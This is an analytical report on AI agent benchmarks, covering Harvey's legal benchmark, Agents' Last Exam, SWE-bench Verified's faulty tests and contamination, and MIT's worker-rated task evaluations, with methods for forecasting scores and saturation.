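Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) gives an AI agent the files of a client matter and a request of about fifty words, phrased as a partner would put it to an associate. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to find the contract clauses that take effect when the company is sold, work out what they could cost, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion requires the memo to point out that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale.

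The first version of Harvey's benchmark had 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task, and a task passes only if the work meets all of its criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because the missing risk could change the economics of the deal. That is fair for a missed risk, but the criteria also cover severity ratings and formatting choices, so a memo can score zero for a single fault that a supervising lawyer could often correct in minutes.

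At least four organisations have run the benchmark, each in its own way. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives Harvey's first scores and a cost of about $51 per task for the leading model. Artificial Analysis published *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) in July, and Vals AI published *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) in November. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* covers a larger public version, with 1,749 tasks and about 57 criteria per task.

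| Date | Tester | Tasks | Grader | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2026 | Grupen and colleagues | Harvey's private set | Several model families, averaged | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| 7 July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 120 private tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| 19 November 2026 | Vals AI | 120 private tasks, after corrections | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
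| November 2026 | Mercor | Public set | A language model | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.4% |

The top score nearly quadrupled in six months, but the scores in these rows aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, left out Harvey's document tools and required exact file names. Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis or with its own earlier version. Artificial Analysis has since changed its measure too, and its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* averages the verdicts of a panel of judges and gives zero to any task with a material hallucination.

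The two November scores for Gemini 4 Argon are almost identical, although one comes from public tasks and the other from private ones. That is some evidence against contamination, at least for this model. However, Mercor's 5.4-point margin of error is too wide for 1,749 tasks, which suggests it ran no more than about 260 of them.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Remote Labor Index but passed only 5.0% of the tasks in the Vals AI run. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had led the July run with 14.2%. A forecaster who followed only Anthropic's models would have seen a decline between these two runs, which could be due to the harness, the judges or the model itself.

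### Why the scores stay low and then rise fast

If an agent meets each of n criteria independently with probability q, it passes the task with probability qⁿ, as in the earlier example of the ten-part freelance project.

| Criteria met (q) | Tasks passed with 50 criteria | Tasks passed with 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 8% | 5% |
| 97% | 22% | 16% |
| 98% | 36% | 30% |
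| 99% | 61% | 55% |

With 60 criteria, raising q from 90% to 95% adds about four points to the pass rate, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 50. When q is close to 1, halving the share of missed criteria raises the pass rate to roughly its square root. An agent that halved its misses at regular intervals would therefore go from 1% to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%, so its score would rise slowly, then faster, then more slowly again, even though it was improving at a steady pace.

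Real agents pass far more tasks than this formula predicts.

| Model | Tester | Criteria met | Pass rate if independent (q⁶⁰) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis | 91.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis | 93.6% | 1.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI | 94.6% | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI | 96.3% | 10.4% | 27.1% |

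The difference arises because misses cluster. In the acquisition task, each legal issue has four to nine criteria, so an agent that overlooks one issue can miss all of them at once. In the extreme case, where an agent always meets either all or none of the criteria for each of the nine issues, a q of 97% would give a pass rate of 0.97⁹, or 76%, instead of 18%. For a given q, clustering raises the pass rate because a task fails whether the agent misses one criterion or six.

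Misses also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that met 96% of the criteria on every task would pass 9% of the tasks. One that met 99% on half the tasks and 93% on the rest would have the same average but pass 28%. Difficulty does vary in Vals AI's results, where 44 models passed an average of 30.5% of the tasks on energy and natural resources, compared with about 12% overall.

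The clustering can be measured by the number of independent criteria that would produce the real pass rate, which is ln(pass rate)/ln(q). This number ranges from 28 to 35 for the four models above, so a LAB rubric with 60 criteria behaves roughly like one with 30 independent criteria. Scores still stay low and then climb steeply, but the climb starts earlier than the simple formula implies.

Grading without partial credit also magnifies faults in the test. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks. If those tasks have about 60 criteria each, the 17 were 0.2% of the total but could have made up to 14% of the tasks impossible to pass. At 60 criteria per task, a judge that wrongly failed 0.5% of met criteria would reject about a quarter of perfect answers if its errors were independent.

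The pass rate for human lawyers could also be surprisingly low. A lawyer who met 97% of the criteria would pass 16% of the tasks if the misses were independent, or 34% to 43% if they clustered as the models' misses do. Nobody has published a pass rate for lawyers on LAB, so we can't tell whether a good associate would score above or below 27%.

### Forecasting the criteria first

As on the Remote Labor Index, a pass rate near zero hides progress. In the July run, 13 of the 28 models failed every task. If each task has the equivalent of 30 independent criteria, a model that improved from meeting half of them to meeting 80% would still pass only about one task in 800.

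Projecting the share of criteria missed and then converting the result into a pass rate may work better. The conversion needs an effective number of criteria, calculated from a model whose share of criteria met and pass rate are both known. Fable 5's July result gives an effective number of 29.5. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria in November, so the conversion predicts a pass rate of 33%, six points above the actual rate. The formula that treats criteria as independent was 17 points too low. This tests only the conversion, because it starts from a known share of criteria, but the conversion held up fairly well across two different harnesses and sets of judges.

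The advantage of forecasting from individual criteria shrinks once the pass rate is well above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the July and November scores came from the same test. A straight line through the pass rates would forecast 62% for November 2027, and a straight line through their log-odds would forecast 77%. The share of missed criteria fell from 6.4% to 3.7% between the two runs. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach 0.8% a year later, for a pass rate of about 75%. That is close to the log-odds forecast, so the criteria add little to it at this stage.

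The shares of criteria met also have to be accurate. If Gemini 4 Argon's 96.3% were one point lower, its predicted pass rate would fall from 27% to 19%, and if it were one point higher, the rate would rise to 39%. A tester can easily shift the share without meaning to. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, but now averages their verdicts, which gives a higher figure for the same work. The steady decline in misses may also not continue if the last few criteria are much harder than those models already meet.

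Allowing a few misses could raise scores a lot. If a pass required 95% of 60 criteria, an agent could miss three. Assuming misses are independent, an agent at Gemini 4 Argon's level would then pass 82% of the tasks instead of 10%. But a lower threshold doesn't guarantee high scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of 50 professional tax assignments with a 95% threshold. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and a single missed criterion can't explain most of the failures.

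### An exam for the replacement claim

Yiyou Sun's team at Berkeley built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam to test the claim that AI agents will soon replace people in most knowledge jobs. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks in 55 occupational fields from projects that experts had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks range from option pricing to brain imaging and video effects. Scripts grade most of the results against a hidden reference, and the team keeps about 90% of the tasks private to limit contamination.

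The best system in June 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, which fully passed 26.2% of the public tasks. It passed 42.4% of the easiest tier and 8.6% of the hardest (3 of 35 tasks), where its mean score was 13.8%. On LAB, agents nearly finish most tasks and fail on a few criteria, but on these tasks they mostly didn't come close. The mean score may understate progress, because in many tasks a submission gets zero if it fails an initial condition, such as a machine-tool path without collisions.

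Sun and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures and attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the specialist software. The pass rate also depended on the harness, with Opus 4.7 passing 14.1% of the tasks in Claude Code and 21.5% in Cursor. A forecaster could easily mistake a gain of that size for an improvement in the model.

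By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6%, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the exam. The archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* ends with Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% overall and 15.8% on the hardest tier, where it passed six of 38 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed one. The same page lists the newest record as 47.5%, by GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1. Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on that version, which has 122 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The change of version therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from 38.2% to 47.5%.

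These scores count against any claim that agents can already do almost all knowledge work unaided, but the prediction Sun set out to test runs to the end of 2027. Even a very high score by then would not confirm the prediction. Sun and colleagues hold that passing the exam shows an agent is ready for sustained work in a profession, but version 1.1 has only two legal tasks, one social science task and no published human baseline.

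### Replacing solved tests with harder ones

The exam's makers say that many agent benchmarks are saturating quickly, and other developers have responded by replacing theirs. For Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, Mercor lists a top score of 87.3% on version 2.1 and 59.6% on version 4.0. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced its predecessor's mostly short and narrow computer tasks with long workflows across several applications. Snorkel AI lists a best result of 44.3% on the 108 workflows.

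If developers keep only the tests that models fail, sceptics of AI can always cite, in good faith, a new benchmark on which it does badly, however much work it can do. Mercor discarded accounting tasks that were too easy for models, and the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents scored zero. A low first score on such a test can't show what share of a profession's work AI still can't do, and it doesn't refute a correct prediction of the score on the old test.

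But a solved test can no longer measure progress, and solving it may not indicate much about performance on longer work. In June, the GPT-5.5 system that scored 82% on Terminal-Bench passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks on Agents' Last Exam. The new tasks in these examples require an agent to carry information through a whole project, as an employer would also expect, rather than just solve trickier versions of the old tasks.

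Newly written tasks can also show that an old score overstated a model's ability. On Mercor's leaderboards, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 83.5% on the original Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and 47.5% on a set Mercor wrote to extend them. Contamination could explain some of that gap, but so could harder tasks. New tasks can also be easier. On HLE, an academic test, Claude Opus 5 scores 52.0% on the original questions and 61.0% on Mercor's additions.

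Whether a harder test changes the standard depends mostly on how its makers chose the tasks. If they list the work people do and sample from it before seeing how models perform, a low score is evidence that models still can't do some of that work. The middle tier of Agents' Last Exam comes closest to this kind of sampling, because its 55 tasks include at least one from every field. On the archived leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passes 22.4% of that tier and Opus 5.5 passes 32.7%. These figures are more relevant to the replacement claim than the score on the hardest tier. However, with one task per field, they give small occupations as much weight as large ones.

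## SWE-bench Verified: what a nearly perfect score showed

SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, is one of the solved benchmarks that developers have been replacing. OpenAI released it in August 2024, so it has a longer record than any of the professional-task benchmarks above. In February 2026 the best score was about 81% and had barely moved for three months. An audit suggested that this was already near the highest achievable score, but by November the best score had reached 98.2%.

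### Five hundred real bug fixes

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each begins with an issue, which is a bug report or request filed there. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works, while the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

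The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, chosen after programmers reviewed 1,699 of the originals, with three people reviewing each task. The subset is still much narrower than a programmer's job, and Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

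### A plateau that wasn't the ceiling

Progress slowed in 2025. Anthropic's reported scores, compiled in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, rose by less than nine points in the nine months to February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November 2025 (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025), and its successor did no better in the same set-up.

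| Date | Model | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 (model release) | Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | Mercor |
| November 2026 (leaderboard) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% | Mercor |

The testers used different scaffolds, which can affect scores a lot. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold.

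On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82. The tests were too narrow in 49 tasks. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails. Another 26 tasks had tests for features missing from the description. In one mathematics library, the human fix dealt with three issues and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

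OpenAI judged the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. They make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which implies a maximum score of 90–95%. Under either estimate, the plateau at 81% looked like the start of saturation.

Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* hadn't been sure that such a score was possible. His method for converting scores on this benchmark into time horizons put the new model at 34 hours, up from 6 for Opus 4.6. But he had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the results "could really be anything". Under the log-odds formula, for example, the jump from 80.8% to 93.9%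 is a gain of 1.3 if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.7 if it is 95%.

Opus 5.5 has since scored 98.2%, above both estimated ceilings. It fails about nine tasks on a typical attempt, so it must pass at least 73 of the 82 that OpenAI considered nearly or completely impossible.

### Remembered answers

A model can pass a test with a hidden requirement if it already knows the requirement. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

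GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. This kind of knowledge helps with repairing old versions of well-known software, but not with a company's private code, because later versions of that code haven't been published.

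The April jump suggests that OpenAI went too far when it concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. OpenAI had recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found much less contamination. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score on Pro rose from 53.4% to 77.8%. That is a gain of 1.1 in log-odds, close to the 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

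Anthropic also looked for memorised answers by having a Claude model estimate how likely it was that each fix came from memory. *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that removing the suspicious tasks, 8–15% of the total, narrowed Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The check relies mostly on copied code and comments, so it could miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes it differently. Still, two quite different comparisons both suggest that most of the improvement between these two models was real, though the scores themselves are more doubtful.

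### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

The tests can also pass fixes that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them, along with 47 of the human fixes that the projects had originally accepted.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human fixes, so METR treated 68% as the human baseline and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points below their automatic test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Human programmers normally get comments and try again, but the models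 couldn't, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a basic limit on the models' ability.

Forecasts depend on how fast the two measures rose as well as the gap between them. The maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Counting only record-setting models reduced the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. It is therefore unclear whether the benchmark exaggerated the rate of progress or only the level.

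The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark on which maintainers set the standard for an acceptable fix, offers a more recent comparison. On Mercor's November leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on FrontierCode, compared with 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Harder tasks must explain some of that gap, but it still shows that we can conclude little from a nearly perfect score on the older test.

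### Old tasks against newly written ones

Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified and ran some models on both sets. The table combines Mercor's November leaderboard with an earlier one. Every score on the new tasks matches a whole number of successes out of 150 attempts, or three per task, so these scores don't include any of the old tasks.

| Model | 500 original tasks | 50 new tasks | Change |
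|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | −17.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | −11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 63.3% | −25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 67.3% | −15.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 70.7% | −11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% | +0.9 |

Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Terra by 18 points on the original tasks and ties with it on the new ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, both models' scores should have dropped. Contamination fits the pattern better, but 50 tasks are too few to be confident. The 18-point difference between the two models' score changes has a standard error of about 8 or 9 points if the errors are independent. The same difference for Opus 4.8 and Terra is 26 points, or nearly three standard errors, but it is the largest among 21 possible pairs of models.

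Two other explanations are possible. Developers may have tuned some models to the old test by training them on similar bug fixes from the same projects, without using the test tasks themselves. Mercor also sells training tasks, so a model whose developer bought some may do better on anything Mercor writes.

The faulty tests also complicate the comparison, because a model that can't pass them has an artificially low score on the original tasks, which could hide a drop on harder new ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may be an example. It scores 98.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister test in nine other programming languages, but only 82.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit implies that a model that failed only the faulty tasks would score slightly higher, at 83.6%.

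Mercor has extended other benchmarks in the same way, with very different results.

| Benchmark | New tasks | Model | Original tasks | New tasks' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 99 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 99 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| GDPval | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| GDPval | 132 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 447 | Claude Opus 5 | 52.0% | 61.0% |
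| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 447 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.9% | 70.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, scores for models from different companies drop by similar amounts, which could mean that the new tasks are harder or that the models had equal exposure to the old ones. The new HLE questions are clearly easier, and GPT-5.6 Terra gains 26 points on them while Fable 5 gains 7. On both HLE and SWE-bench Verified, Terra does about 18 or 19 points better relative to Fable 5 on the new tasks than on the originals. Either Anthropic's models had more exposure to the originals, or Mercor's tasks happen to suit Terra.

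Mercor's GDPval figures show how a nearly solved test can understate progress. On an earlier Mercor leaderboard, Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original tasks and 62.9% on the new ones. Opus 5.5 scored less than 3 points higher on the original tasks but 13 points higher on the new ones, assuming Mercor kept the same new tasks. These figures aren't win-or-tie rates, so they don't measure parity with professionals.

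### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing old tasks with new ones changes several things at once. A better design would change one at a time:

| Comparison | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original tasks and versions rewritten so that the old answer is wrong | Memorised answers |
| New tasks from the 12 familiar projects and equally hard ones from unfamiliar projects | Tuning to the benchmark's material |
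| Skilled people's scores on the original tasks and on the new ones | Harder new tasks |

Anthropic has tried the first of these on CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers. Its researchers rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten questions, which is good evidence that memorised answers contributed little. But later models score 8 to 11 points lower on Mercor's entirely new chart questions than on the originals, probably only because the new questions are harder.

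Anthropic stopped reporting MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, for Mythos Preview after finding a large fraction of the test's images in its training data. Opus 5.5 drops from 87.4% on the original questions to 51.0% on Mercor's new ones. Contamination is a much more plausible cause of this drop than of the one on the charts, although the drop alone couldn't have shown that.

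Another way to test for memorisation is to withhold what a model needs to work out an answer. BrowseComp is a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview answered 24% of them correctly, or 15% counting only short responses. Anthropic treats the 15% figure as a rough upper limit on memorisation, because the model was visibly deducing some of the longer answers.

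Any of these designs needs more tasks than Mercor wrote for SWE-bench Verified. A score of 78.7% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 420 tasks.

### What counts as saturation

The plateau at 81% and the scores above 95% look similar on a chart because several top models cluster together in both. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such cases. A benchmark is *saturated* if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level it seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and better models may separate again. The paper cited SWE-bench Verified as a plateau caused by faults in the test. In hindsight, the benchmark had stagnated at 81%, since scores later rose above 95%.

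Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test of n tasks:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

An index near 1 means that the top five are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call anything from 0.7 upwards high. Applying the formula to Mercor's November scores gives these results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Fifth-best score | Index |
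|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 98.2% | 93.5% | 0.53 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 96.2% | 94.6% | 0.96 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 0.98 |

GPQA Diamond is saturated by any reasonable standard, and Anthropic said in June that it planned to stop reporting it. FrontierCode has a higher index than GPQA Diamond even though the top models score barely 50% on it, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation without a separate estimate of the ceiling. SWE-bench Verified gets only a moderate index because the fifth-best model scores almost five points below the best. Comparing the best score with the third-best instead would raise its index to 0.89.

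Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks under two years old and 55% among those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis of all the factors together, age and the number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were also less saturated than others of similar age.

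Keeping the tasks private made no clear difference, nor did asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. The result on privacy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The advantage of large benchmarks is partly built into the formula, because with the same scores, more tasks mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index. That is reasonable for a measure of whether a test can separate models, but it doesn't mean models take longer to solve a larger test.

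### Forecasting the date of saturation

A forecast of benchmark saturation should start with an estimate of the highest achievable score, preferably based on an audit of randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so it could have missed faults in the others.

The audit should also separate tasks that nobody can pass from tasks that a model can pass with outside knowledge. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the practical limit at about 93%, and frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. They have not exceeded that limit, probably because a wrong answer key penalises correct answers. Models exceeded the limits estimated for SWE-bench Verified because they can guess or remember the name of a function.

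If their errors are independent, two models that score near 95% on 500 tasks must differ by about 2.7 points for the test to distinguish them. Near 87% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they must differ by about 10 points. A benchmark is effectively saturated once the room left below the ceiling is smaller than the difference needed to distinguish models. With a ceiling of 100%, that happens at about 98.5% on a test of 500 tasks and at 92% on a test of 89. Comparing models task by task can distinguish them for somewhat longer.

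The forecaster can then extend the log-odds line to that score. For SWE-bench Verified, a line through Anthropic's 72.7% in May 2025 and 80.9% that November gives very different dates depending on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Score at saturation | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| 83.6%, from OpenAI's audit | 78.5% | Already reached by November 2025 |
| 95%, from Epoch AI's lower error estimate | 91.6% | April 2027 |
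| 100% | 98.5% | November 2028 |

The score reached 98.2% in November 2026. A forecaster who accepted the ceiling from OpenAI's audit would have stopped watching just before the largest jump in the series. A forecast with a ceiling of 100% came closest to the truth, but its date was still about two years too late because the trend line couldn't account for a model like Mythos Preview.

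## MIT's worker evaluations: a slower trend across thousands of tasks

SWE-bench Verified covers bug fixes in 12 Python projects. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested AI more broadly, on thousands of tasks from across the US economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) estimate that in mid-2024 frontier models succeeded on about 60% of text tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and that by autumn 2025 they succeeded on just over 70%. They forecast success rates of 88% to 97% on most text tasks by 2030. This is rapid progress, but much slower than on the benchmarks above.

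### Workers rate AI answers in their own occupations

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the 18,786 listed tasks as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned them into scenarios of about 150 words. In one five-minute task, a waiter must write three bills for one table after the restaurant's till fails, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. In a week-long task, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer.

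Five AI models answered each scenario, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models replied in at most 700 words of text. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated all five answers from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would view them. The researchers found these workers through Prolific, a survey platform, and didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

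A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient", so a manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. One of the poor restaurant answers charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the discount had already cut the price of the whole plate to $6.

### The fitted trend

Mertens and colleagues fitted one formula to the ratings of the frontier models:

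success rate = σ(a + b × log₁₀T + d × R)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index, T is the time the task takes a person, in minutes, and R is the model's release date, in years since the start of 2023. Success means a rating of at least 7. The July 2026 version of the paper gives a = 0.438, b = −0.308 and d = 0.411. For a 90-minute task and a model released in mid-May 2024, the log-odds are 0.438 − 0.602 + 0.563, or about 0.40, which corresponds to a 60% success rate. For a model released 15 months later, the rate is 71%.

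Each year of progress therefore adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Longer tasks are only slightly harder. Across all 41 models, the log-odds are 0.27 lower for a task that takes ten times as long, which reduces a 60% success rate by 6.6 points. METR found a relationship between task length and success four times as steep on software and research tasks.

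The paper's title contrasts two patterns of progress. If success falls steeply with task length, AI goes abruptly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, like a crashing wave. If the link is weak, AI improves on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide. Newer models in the study beat older ones by about the same amount at every length, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The link between task length and success was statistically clear in only half of the 22 job families, and there was no sign of it in legal work, which had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%.

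When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small gain in success rate translates into a large gain in the length of task AI can do. According to the formula, the task length AI can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which makes it about 22 times as long after a year. Yet the same year of progress raises the success rate on a 90-minute task by only about eight percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, since the doubling time can be very short even if AI barely improves.

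### What changed between April and July

The first version of the paper appeared in April, while the researchers were still collecting ratings.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Headline success rate, mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | About 50% to 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours | About 60% to above 70% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Forecast at minimally sufficient quality | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |
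| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.369 | 0.411 |
| Doubling time for task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |

The July figures look much better than April's because the headline task is shorter and the forecast is for a year later. For 90-minute tasks, the April formula also gives a rise from 60% to 70%. It gives 92% for the start of 2030, compared with 94% from the July formula, so the revision raised the forecast for the same task and date by less than two points.

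The doubling time changed more, mostly because the link between task length and success weakened. This may be partly due to the order in which workers saw the five answers. Mertens and colleagues used a fixed order for three-quarters of the April ratings, but for only a fifth of the July total. In the July data, the link is weaker where the order was random.

More ratings also made the estimate of the trend more precise. The yearly gain now has a standard error of 0.020, so sampling error would move the 2030 forecast by only about one point either way. The July version still uses the same 41 models, so it measures progress up to August 2025 more accurately but has no information about progress since then.

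### The forecast for the first year

The forecast is easy to check with a straight line in log-odds. A rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or 0.35 a year. The fitted formula gives slightly higher figures because its rate for August 2025 is 71% and its yearly gain is larger.

| Date | Line through 60% and 70% | July formula, 90-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 70% | 71% |
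| August 2026 | 77% | 79% |
| August 2027 | 83% | 85% |
| Start of 2030 | 92% | 94% |

This trend doesn't support a forecast of near-perfect work within a year, even at minimally sufficient quality. Mustafa Suleyman expected AI to fully automate most white-collar tasks by August 2027. The formula predicts that AI will still fail about one in seven 90-minute text tasks then, and that it won't reach a 99% success rate until 2034. Going from 71% to 99% in one year would have required the log-odds of success to grow nine times as fast as they did.

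Scores on other tests have risen almost that fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, compared with the 3.7 needed here. The MIT trend gives little support to the one-year forecasts, but it can't rule them out, because progress may have sped up after the study's newest models were released.

The date in the first row of the forecast has already arrived. Testing one current model on the same scenarios would take about 400 independent ratings to measure a success rate near 79% with a standard error of two percentage points. The same workers would also have to rate an older model's answers, to check that their standards hadn't changed.

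### A higher standard means a later date

The required quality affects the forecast at least as much as the length of the task.

| Required rating | Share of all answers | Time for the failure rate to halve | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7, minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 2.2–2.8 years | 88–97% |
| At least 8, average worker | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| 9, better than average | 27.0% | 3.2–4.5 years | 78–91% |

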